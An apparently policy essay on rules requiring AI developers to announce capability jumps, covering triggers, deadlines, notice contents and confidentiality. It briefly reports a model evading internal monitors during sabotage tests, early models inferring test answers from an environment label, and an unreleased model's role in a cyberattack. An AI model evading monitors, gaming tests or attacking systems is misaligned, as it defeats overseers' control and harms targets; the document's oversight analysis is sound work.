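METR's published horizons leave out internal models and some public ones. In August, its page still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as lacking a horizon. A notice rule would therefore have to require the project, or an evaluator with access to its internal models, to run the tests. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, which is short compared with a doubling time of several months. If there isn't time to run a test, the ECI can serve as a rough substitute. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the ECI corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

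As with the ECI, a model too strong for the tests should meet the trigger automatically. The evaluator could report only a minimum for the length of tasks such a model can complete, as METR did for Mythos Preview. If a state project used secret tasks, outsiders would have to trust its figures for how long its own staff took to complete them. The project could provide a check by letting an independent evaluator run some of METR's tasks on the same model.

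### After the November update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's new edition, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that models did worse when a task required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

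A 40-hour trigger would not have worked with the January suite, which had too few long tasks to measure that level. The new suite makes it easier to measure, but public models have now roughly reached it. A 40-hour rule adopted today would therefore apply to the leading projects almost immediately, and the public would learn little from it about their next jump.

A fourfold increase in task length can already serve as a supporting trigger, provided evaluators test the old and new models on the same edition of the suite and score cheating the same way. For a project starting at 40 hours, the next notice would be due at 160 hours, or about a month of work. If Astra was at 40 hours in early September, a doubling time of 3.6 months would put OpenAI's next notice in April 2027. By then, evaluators would need a good supply of tasks that take a skilled person several months.

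## Triggers based on named capabilities and the automation of AI research

A general index can miss a model that becomes dangerous in one field, as the ECI did with GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability. A rule can cover such cases by listing specific capabilities, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The rule sets a test and a passing score for each capability, and a project must give notice when one of its models passes.

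A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its results as a lower bound, because different prompts, extra training or longer runs might draw out more. A list therefore also needs an earlier trigger that requires notice when the project can no longer rule the capability out. OpenAI has already given this kind of notice voluntarily. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early results for Astra were too strong to rule out the Critical level, and the company confirmed that level less than four weeks later.

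Testers need a hard, realistic task to show that a model has a dangerous ability. To rule the ability out, they can use easier tasks that any model with the ability should be able to do. Once a model passes the easier tasks, the project should give notice even if nobody has yet run the realistic one.

### What the companies list

The large developers' safety frameworks already list capabilities that would lead the companies to strengthen their safeguards. The table paraphrases OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

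| Framework | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for a novice making a known severe threat | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting significant flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering process without people | Either of two conditions, given below |
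| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | No formal threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe things a model can do, so a tester can check them by giving the model a task. Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on expected harm, so applying them also requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack and how often defenders would stop them. Two assessors who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether a model has crossed one of Google DeepMind's thresholds, because their estimates may differ.

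*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34% (for the May 2025 version), OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most companies promised only to "consider" important steps such as a pause.

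A low score shows that outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had crossed one of its own thresholds. It does not show that the company is careless, because the reviewers deliberately set an ambitious standard and judged only what companies had written down. Companies can also remove precise wording. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

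The same review found that companies had almost no process for identifying new kinds of risk. Any list of capabilities has this weakness, because a model that gains an ability nobody thought of will not meet a trigger on the list. A rule that uses a list should also include a general trigger, such as a step on the ECI.

### How test scores meet a biological threshold

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology based on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. On three of them, the threshold is roughly the score of an 80th-percentile human expert. On the fourth, which is multiple-choice, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

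| Test | Level that counts | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two tests on its unadjusted scores and three once OpenAI counted refusals as successes. OpenAI makes this adjustment because safety training leads a model to decline questions it might be able to answer. Without the adjustment, a project could make a model look less capable just by training it to refuse more often. A rule should either count refusals as successes or require the project to test a version of the model without refusal training. OpenAI uses such a version for some of its tests of the Critical level. The rule must also specify how many tests a model has to pass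 to trigger an announcement.

Astra passed none of the four tests that OpenAI uses for the Critical level in biology. Three of these were new, and OpenAI chose their passing thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It admitted that setting the thresholds was difficult and expects to change them. It also retired two older tests in the same document. A flaw in one of them let early versions of the model work out the number of correct answers from a label in the test environment.

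The new tests may well be better, but a project that can replace both the test and the passing level while assessing a model can also change the outcome. Someone outside the project should approve such changes. The project should also run the old test once more on the new model and publish the result, as OpenAI did here.

### Why Astra met the Critical cyber threshold

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it meets either of these conditions:

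- It can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

The benchmark scores were the weakest part of the evidence. In a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the flaws during training. On one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI then built a test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

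OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. This nearly matches the wording of the first condition, since the software was real, the flaws were unknown and nobody guided the model.

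The security company Irregular, an outside tester, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Whether Astra met the threshold depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many", although Irregular's successes add phones and cloud databases. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, and Irregular's results don't show that this was wrong. But a project that wanted to stay silent could have cited the same results as proof that its model had not reached the threshold. A notice rule should name a set of systems, state which defences must be switched on, and give the number of systems a model has to break into.

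The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Such a network, known as a range, provides evidence for the second condition, because the model has to link many steps together instead of exploiting a single flaw. The rule has to state whether it counts steps or complete attacks. Suppose that a model fails each step with the same independent probability, and that a failure ends the attempt:

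| Success rate at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

A model with a 95% success rate at each step completes fewer than half the steps on average, but in ten attempts it would have an 88% chance of completing the whole attack at least once. An attacker may need only one success, so a notice should be due after one complete attack within a stated number of attempts. The average number of steps is more useful for the earlier trigger, because a rising average gives warning before the first complete attack. A complete attack would meet OpenAI's second condition only if the simulated network were as well defended as a real hardened target.

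### Why automated research belongs on the list

Many authors worry most about AI that can do AI research, because it could bring all the other capabilities sooner. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Participants disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration was, but broadly agreed it was possible. They described a scenario in which research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company.

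The three companies define the danger differently. Anthropic refers to a doubled rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level refers to a fivefold rate or to a research agent better than any human scientist. Google DeepMind refers to AI that has helped speed up progress substantially from historical rates.

METR estimated in October that Anthropic's ECI scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. That pace is just short of the doubling in Anthropic's own standard, though the margin of error includes a doubling, and far short of OpenAI's standard. Under Google DeepMind's wording, a company could argue either way, because most people would consider 1.9 times substantial but the framework gives no number. Of the three standards, only Anthropic's is both measurable and low enough to give an early warning.

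A trigger set at full automation would be much too late. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took Anthropic's planned changes into account, repeated this objection. Both reviews covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview.

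### Two thresholds from 2025

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two thresholds after a workshop with 20 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society.

A developer crosses the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The paper defines this as the point at which losing the agents would reduce the productivity of software research more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. If AI makes research X times as fast, losing it reduces output by a fraction 1 − 1/X. If output is proportional to staff, halving the staff halves output, so the developer crosses the threshold when X exceeds 2. But chips also limit research, so halving the staff may reduce output by less than half. If output rises with the square root of staff numbers, the layoffs reduce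 it by only 29%, and a speed-up of about 1.4 times is enough. The definition is clear, but to apply it, a project would have to estimate the effect of hypothetical layoffs.

The second threshold concerns agents that could improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities within about a year. The agents would have to do this using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, with help from at most a few people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

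Clymer and colleagues want a developer to be rapidly telling its home government about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research by the time it reaches the second threshold. They don't propose a specific measure for this threshold, because nobody can reliably predict how far a period of self-improvement will go. They also call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The first could become a trigger if an evaluator set the method for estimating the two losses, but the second is a forecast, and a project could defend almost any prediction.

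### What to measure

For the first threshold, Clymer and colleagues suggest watching how much code AI agents write, whether they can do research tasks that take people weeks, and how useful technical staff find them. For the second, they add the speed of algorithmic progress, the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous capabilities, and controlled trials comparing staff who use AI with staff who don't.

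Toner and colleagues sort a longer list of indicators into three groups. General tests, such as METR's time horizon, may give early warning but don't measure automation directly. Tests of AI research skills progress from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy, but Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the last two. Evidence from inside companies includes research spending, hiring, the size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI, and the gap between internal and public models. This evidence reflects real work, but it may arrive late and contain trade secrets.

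They rated three indicators as especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks that AI can complete, measures of the pace of AI research, and researchers' own impressions. Hiring is less useful as a trigger because a company might sideline its researchers well before changing whom it employs.

A rule can't rely on public benchmarks to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that they can't show this and that evidence from inside companies is needed. However, Toner and colleagues warn that strict reporting duties could make companies more guarded about what they now share informally. One of their options is a general report for the public and a more detailed one for the government. A public notice could likewise give the total but leave out how the company organises its research.

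### Share of work, productivity and progress

Anthropic has published the most numbers, and they support different conclusions about how much AI has sped up its research. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, relayed by gentic.news, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had roughly quadrupled their output. Anthropic's index, published in September, shows Claude "leading" under 1% of the company's AI research in February and 26% in August. Yet in August the company did not believe its research was twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

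These figures can all be accurate because they measure different things. A share of work says little about productivity if the rest of the work takes as long as before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall speed-up when AI does a fraction p of the work s times as fast:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If writing code took half of a research team's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the team would work only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI instantly finished the 26% of research that it leads, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, assuming AI gave no help with the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this effect at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

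AI can also add work that nobody would otherwise have done. One employee told the CSET workshop that he was using AI to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. If an index counts each one as a piece of research, the share of work done by AI rises steeply, although the last few hundred may help the company only a little.

Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because they also need chips for their experiments. If progress rose with the square root of both research labour and computing power, making every researcher four times as productive with the same computing power would only double the pace. The estimate of four times is itself doubtful. METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated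 answers to such surveys. Progress can also get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Toner and colleagues call it a "fizzle" if automation keeps increasing but capabilities level off.

Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, such as new data centres or more staff. METR's figure of 1.9, which compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, therefore measures something different from the company's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research. That estimate requires a comparison with how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. The cause shouldn't matter for a public notice. If a project's capabilities are improving twice as fast, the public has the same reason to be told, whether the speedup comes from AI researchers or more chips. The notice can give the project's view of the cause separately.

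### The available numbers as triggers

Suppose that a rule had required notice once AI did half of a project's research work, or once research or progress became twice as fast. Whether Anthropic owed a notice would depend entirely on the measure:

| Measure | Latest figure given above | Notice due? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% | Yes |
| Staff's estimate of their own output | About 4 times | Yes |
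| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% | No |
| Speed-up caused by AI, as judged by Anthropic | Less than 2 times | No |
| Growth in ECI scores, compared with the past | 1.9 times | No, but within the margin of error |

The share of code is a poor trigger because it has little room left to rise and counts trivial changes along with important ones. The index of Claude-led research is more promising. It rose from almost nothing to 25% in six months, while Anthropic still judged the speed-up to be less than twofold, so it might give earlier warning than a measure of research speed. A rule could require notice when the index reaches 10%, 25% and 50%, and Anthropic would already have reached the first two levels.

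But Anthropic chose the definition of "leads" and used its own models to rate the work. A company could get a different percentage by dividing the same research into tasks differently. An outside evaluator should therefore set the categories, weight tasks by how long they would take people, and check a random sample of the ratings.

OpenAI's claim in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" is harder to use. The company means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Three days earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra was below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI compares in its framework to giving each researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra had fixed 78% of 41 problems from the company's own research, many of which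 had taken experienced staff hours or days to solve.

The two statements are consistent, because an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. But the job title in the rule matters a great deal, since a trigger at "intern" would have required a notice in September and one at "mid-career engineer" would not have. A better rule would name the tasks, the success rate and how much help people may give.

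For research automation, the best combination is to require an announcement each time the share of research led by AI reaches a stated level, and another when the pace of progress doubles from a fixed baseline. The first trigger may give early warning, and the second captures an acceleration whatever its cause. Staff estimates and the share of code written by AI belong in the notice as background.

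### When the project belongs to a state

A state may build a system specifically to break into computers. Thresholds based on harm would then work badly, because officials could argue that lawful intelligence work causes no harm of the kind the rule covers. A threshold based on what the system can do avoids that argument. The tests and targets could stay classified while the project announced only which named capability its system had reached, although a government would be reluctant to disclose even that about a cyber weapon.

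Research automation is easier to announce, because a percentage reveals no target or method. But it is harder to check in a state project, which may not publish the accounts or job advertisements that would let outsiders notice a change in spending or hiring. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider gathering intelligence on research automation at foreign companies beyond their jurisdiction. Other governments could gather similar intelligence on a secretive state project, but they would probably keep their findings secret too.

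## When the clock starts, who is told and what the notice says

Even with a good trigger, the public may hear about a capability jump months late if the deadline runs from the wrong event. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the public learned of it on 7 April. A 14-day deadline counted from the first day of internal use would have run out on 10 March. A deadline counted from general release would not have started that spring, because Anthropic had decided against one.

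### Five possible starting points

| The clock starts at | What it catches | What it misses | How to prove the date later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan to train | Large training runs, before a model exists | Jumps that need little extra compute | Budgets, chip reservations, power contracts |
| The end of training | Finished models that nobody uses yet | Early versions that staff use while training continues | Time stamps on saved copies of the model |
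| First internal use | Models that the project never releases | Accidents during testing; gains made after the first day | Access logs and approval records |
| First test over the line | The capability jump itself | Models that nobody has tested properly | Test logs, preferably held by an outside evaluator |
| Release | Models that outsiders can use | Everything the project keeps to itself | The date is public |

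A project revises its plans many times, so a rule that aims for the earliest possible warning should start the clock when the training run begins, because the run leaves a record in the data centre.

The end of training is hard to date. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company saved several versions of Mythos Preview during training, and staff received an early one. A clock tied to the final version would therefore have started after staff began using the model. A project that keeps training can also claim that it has not finished. Still, a clock that starts when training ends would have covered the oldest of the three unreleased models that Anthropic had in early November, because that model finished training in July.

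A rule based on internal use has to define "use". Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed when it does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that development depends on. Two companies already have procedures that could determine when the clock starts. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff. OpenAI requires Astra models to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most staff can use them as coding agents. The day a project approves a model for use outside the testing team would be a clear legal starting point.

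But a model can do harm before that approval. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. A release clock would never have started for that model, and an internal-use clock might not have either, since the attack happened during a test. A rule therefore needs a second clock that starts with the first test result above the threshold, and a date by which the project must run the test.

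### Why not wait for the release?

Most current rules tie disclosure to a model's release. This is convenient because companies already test the model and write a system card then. But they are also in a great hurry, so they will probably write any extra document quickly and badly, and take up safety researchers' time doing it.

Much of the danger may also have passed unreported by release day, because staff have usually been running the model for weeks and someone could already have stolen it. If the paperwork is due at release, people may come to think the risk begins then. Charnock and colleagues add that system cards may never cover uses unconnected with a particular release, such as continuing AI research.

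There are several alternatives:

- A company could report every quarter, or within a month of a release, so that the report doesn't hold anything up.
- The deadline could run from the day a model crosses a threshold, whether or not the company releases it.
- A company could owe a report on any internal model that is much more capable than its released ones and has been in use for longer than a set period. To limit the cost, this could apply only above a certain absolute level of capability.

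Companies' own thresholds are so far apart that a model can improve a great deal without crossing one, and finer thresholds are hard to choose in advance. "Much more capable" needs a number, such as an eight-point increase on the ECI, or a company can stretch the phrase without obviously breaking the rule.

With any of these alternatives, a project can also run a dangerous model before its report is due. While progress is slow, even a delay of a few months might be acceptable, because tests of the last model give some evidence about the next one and safeguards can have several months of margin. Such a delay is much harder to defend now, because at Anthropic's recent pace of 28.8 ECI points a year, its models gain about 7 points in three months, nearly as much as the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

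Requiring disclosure before internal use would avoid this problem, but it would make the rush worse and give companies more reason to resist the rule. These are serious objections to requiring a full safety report at that stage, but much weaker ones to requiring a notice of about a hundred words that records a test result.

### Mythos Preview and Astra

Anthropic held the 24-hour review because early signs in training led it to expect a very capable model. Later tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* places those tests in the month before the 7 April announcement, so the first alarming result probably came in early March. On 7 April Anthropic published the system card and announced that partner organisations would have access.

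OpenAI moved faster. It wrote in a notice dated 7 August that tests over the previous few days had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The company's next update, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), followed on 18 August. It dates the decision to 7 August itself and explains which work the company had paused. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

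The table applies a 14-day deadline to each clock:

| The clock starts at | Mythos Preview: start | Notice due | Astra: start | Notice due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan to train | Not published | Unknown | Not published | Unknown |
| The end of training | After 24 February | After 10 March | Not published | Unknown |
| First internal use | 24 February | 10 March | Not published | Unknown |
| First test over the line | About early March | About late March | By 6 August | By 20 August |
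| Release to customers or partners | 7 April | 21 April | 3 September | 17 September |

Anthropic's announcement came two weeks before the release deadline but four weeks after the internal-use deadline. OpenAI gave notice well before every deadline outsiders can calculate for Astra. But if the clock had started only when OpenAI confirmed the Critical level, the notice would have been due on 15 September, 12 days after customers began using the model. The clock therefore has to start when a project can no longer rule out the capability.

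Outsiders know when Mythos Preview was first used internally only because Anthropic chose to publish the date. The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's system card gives no such date for Astra. A rule should require the project to record the date of each event and to state in the notice when the clock started.

Counting backwards from release would not work well either. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying on 7 August that a safe release needed "a little longer". *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company still declined to give a time frame on 1 September. The release began two days later. Without a release date, nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether a notice was on time. A rule requiring 30 days' notice before release would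 also have delayed Astra until 6 September if notice had been given on 7 August, so the rule would impose a waiting period as well as disclosure.

### How many days?

US public companies must report a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, rather than of the attack, and they must make that decision without unreasonable delay. For Astra, a four-business-day deadline starting on the evening of 6 August would have ended on 12 August, whereas OpenAI took one day.

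That precedent works well for a project that already has its test result, but less well for one that has just begun using a model, because measuring a capability takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, proposes a longer deadline for reports to regulators. It covers any system that is riskier than everything the developer has released because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a novel way that makes its goals harder to check. If the system undermines the developer's earlier argument that internal use is safe, the developer has 14 days to send a new argument, close to California's 15 days for safety incidents. Otherwise, the developer can report the system in its next quarterly report, which is meant to catch small changes that add up.

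One way to choose between deadlines is to compare how far a project could advance before the notice is due. At 28.8 ECI points a year, it would gain about half a point in four business days (usually six calendar days), 1.1 points in 14 days and 7 points in 90. Shortening a quarterly deadline to two weeks therefore cuts the possible advance by about 6 points, far more than the 1.1 points that any further shortening could remove.

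A sensible rule would combine the two:

- The notice is due four business days after the first test result over the line.
- If a project has approved a model for use outside the testing team, it must finish the trigger tests within 14 days. If it has not finished by then, it must publish a notice that gives the results so far and explains what is missing.

Anthropic would have had until 10 March to finish testing Mythos Preview. If it had found a crossing that day, it would have had to give notice by 16 March. If the tests were still unfinished, the notice would have been due on 10 March itself. For Astra, a notice would have been due by 12 August.

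The 14-day limit would also require a notice for a routine model whose tests were running late. This is a drawback, but a project can avoid it by testing on time.

### Who decides when the evidence is mixed

At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. According to its system card, Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of the most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on trends, which it called very noisy, and on staff impressions, which it called inherently subjective. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but was less confident than it had been about any earlier model.

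Anthropic also had to interpret its own wording. One threshold applies to models that can "significantly help" certain groups make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. The company admits that, on a very literal reading, many models already meet this threshold simply by making people more productive. It decided that the threshold meant something more demanding, and expected to revise the text to match. This may well be the better reading, but a company that can both interpret and rewrite a threshold should not be the only judge of whether it owes a notice.

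A fairer arrangement would give an outside evaluator an equal say. The project would have to give notice unless it and the evaluator agreed in writing that the model had not crossed the threshold. If the result was in doubt, the notice would be provisional, and the project would have to confirm or withdraw it within 30 days. OpenAI took 25 days to settle the question for Astra. If the project still disagreed with the evaluator, a public office could decide after the notice had gone out.

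Issuing provisional notices would produce more false alarms than waiting for certainty. The word "provisional" limits the harm, as long as the project publishes any withdrawal as prominently as the original notice. If the project ends up withdrawing most of its provisional notices, the tests need replacing.

Projects may also fear that admitting doubt will expose them to lawsuits. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which summarises a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, proposes protecting developers from liability arising from reporting, and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. Together, these measures would make it safer for a project to give an early, honest notice than to say nothing. The protection should cover reporting but not any harm the model later causes.

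### What the notice says

A notice needs six lines:

1. The measure: which trigger the model met, the baseline, and the date the clock started.
2. The result: the score, its margin of error, and whether the finding is provisional or confirmed. Delaney and colleagues also ask reports to present the strongest argument against their own conclusion. One sentence is enough for this in a notice.
3. The test conditions: the version of the model, the harness, the number of attempts, the spending limit, whether safeguards were on, and who ran the test.
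4. Current internal uses: when they began, what kinds of work the model does, roughly how many staff have access, and whether it runs for minutes, hours or days without human direction.
5. Safeguards: what is in place and what weaknesses testing has found.
6. The next update: a date, and the results that are still missing.

OpenAI's notice of 7 August covered some of these well. It quoted the threshold in full, stated clearly that the finding was uncertain and listed the new safeguards. But it gave no scores, test conditions or date for the next update. On internal use, it said only that the company was pausing activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Readers could tell that Astra might be dangerous, but not how much better it was than GPT-5.6 Sol.

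A notice that leaves out the test conditions can cause confusion. OpenAI's notice mentioned "expert assessments", and Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* attributed them to outside experts, which the notice did not say. The scores OpenAI published on 1 September came from a version with access to Daybreak Blue, its programme for cyber defenders, not the version ordinary customers would get.

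Companies can also report bad news briefly. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

Early results will contain mistakes. OpenAI later changed some of Astra's health-test scores because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. A project should therefore keep the original notice online, with a dated list of corrections.

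### Who is told, and what stays confidential

Charnock and colleagues recommend a general report for the public and a fuller one for regulators or trusted evaluators. The table adapts their approach to a capability notice.

| Subject | In the public notice | In the confidential version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The score and the size of the gain | How the project divides its computing power |
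| Origin of the model | Its relation to released models, after a short delay if necessary | The same information immediately |
| Internal use | Kinds of task and degree of autonomy | The exact place of the model in the training process |
| Safeguards | Kinds of monitoring and overall test results | Details that would help someone evade the monitors |
| Staff access | An approximate number | Vetting procedures and access controls |

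General training methods for making a model behave well are usually safe to publish because they don't reveal a particular weakness, though a description of a specific monitor might reveal one. Delaney and colleagues would put defences against disloyal staff in a separate confidential annex. They also warn that a misbehaving AI system could read whatever a company publishes, so the company should consider this when deciding what to remove. If it leaves out a kind of evidence, it should explain why.

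Software flaws need to be reported to a third group, the people who maintain the software. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. OpenAI was privately reporting two new flaws to the maintainers when it confirmed Astra's Critical level. Both companies told the public what their models could do without describing unfixed flaws, so the need to protect such details does not justify keeping the capability itself secret.

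Embarrassment is not a good reason for secrecy either. The IAPS summary suggests removing a developer's name from potentially damaging reports. This could encourage candour in private reports, but it would not work well for a public notice. Only a few companies could have built the model, so people would soon guess which one had, and if a single project were far ahead, they would know immediately. Without the name, readers also could not compare the claim with the company's earlier ones.

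Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can also understate what its models do. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record could later expose the company. But the record deters misleading claims only if somebody can check it. They note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a comparison of risks, so outside checking is feasible. The evaluator who runs or repeats the trigger test should sign the notice.

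### A specimen notice

The laboratory, models and figures here are invented:

> **Capability notice, 12 May 2027**
>
> On 6 May, Example Lab's unreleased model M7 scored 176 on the ECI (90% interval: 173 to 179). M6, the last model reported, scored 167. This nine-point gain meets the eight-point trigger, but the result is provisional because the true gain may be smaller. An outside evaluator tested both models with the same harness and two attempts per task, with safeguards switched off. About 400 staff have used M7 since 29 April for coding and AI research. It works for up to eight hours without supervision. Monitors check every action and can stop a task, but missed 4% of sabotage attempts in tests. The regulator has the monitoring details, which this notice omits for security. The next update, on 11 June, will include cyber and biology results.

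The notice is due on 12 May, four business days after the test result and a day before the 14-day limit on internal use. It gives no information about how Example Lab trained M7.

A state project could use almost the same text. It might classify the tasks and the harness, but it could still publish the date, the size of the gain and the general kinds of use. The confidential version would have to go to people outside the project's chain of command, such as a committee of the legislature, because the usual regulator might answer to the same ministers as the project. The clock should also start from internal use or the first test result over the threshold, since a state may never release its best system.

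## What an announcement tells rivals

Competitors and foreign governments would read Example Lab's notice on the same day as the public. A notice can reveal four kinds of information, which carry very different risks:

| What a notice may reveal | What a rival could do with it | Does the public need it? |
|---|---|---|
| That a capability is possible | Persuade investors or ministers to pay for matching it | Yes |
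| How far ahead the project is | Cut corners to catch up, or give up | Yes, at least roughly |
| How the project did it | Copy the method | No |
| When the project will act next | Hurry to finish first, or attack in time | Rarely |

Just knowing that something is possible can be valuable. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that estimates in 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. The US government greatly increased its spending once it became confident that a bomb would work. If someone had credibly announced a working bomb in 1940, every other government would have had that confidence at once.

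Most AI notices would reveal much less, because every leading developer already expects the next model to be better. Rivals learn from a nine-point gain like Example Lab's that progress has come somewhat sooner than they thought. A notice that AI could now do all of a laboratory's research would be closer to the bomb example.

A project can't take such news back. *The Closing Window* points out that once other states know that a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy. The files of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy is easy to hide.

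### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical argument against publicity. In its model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

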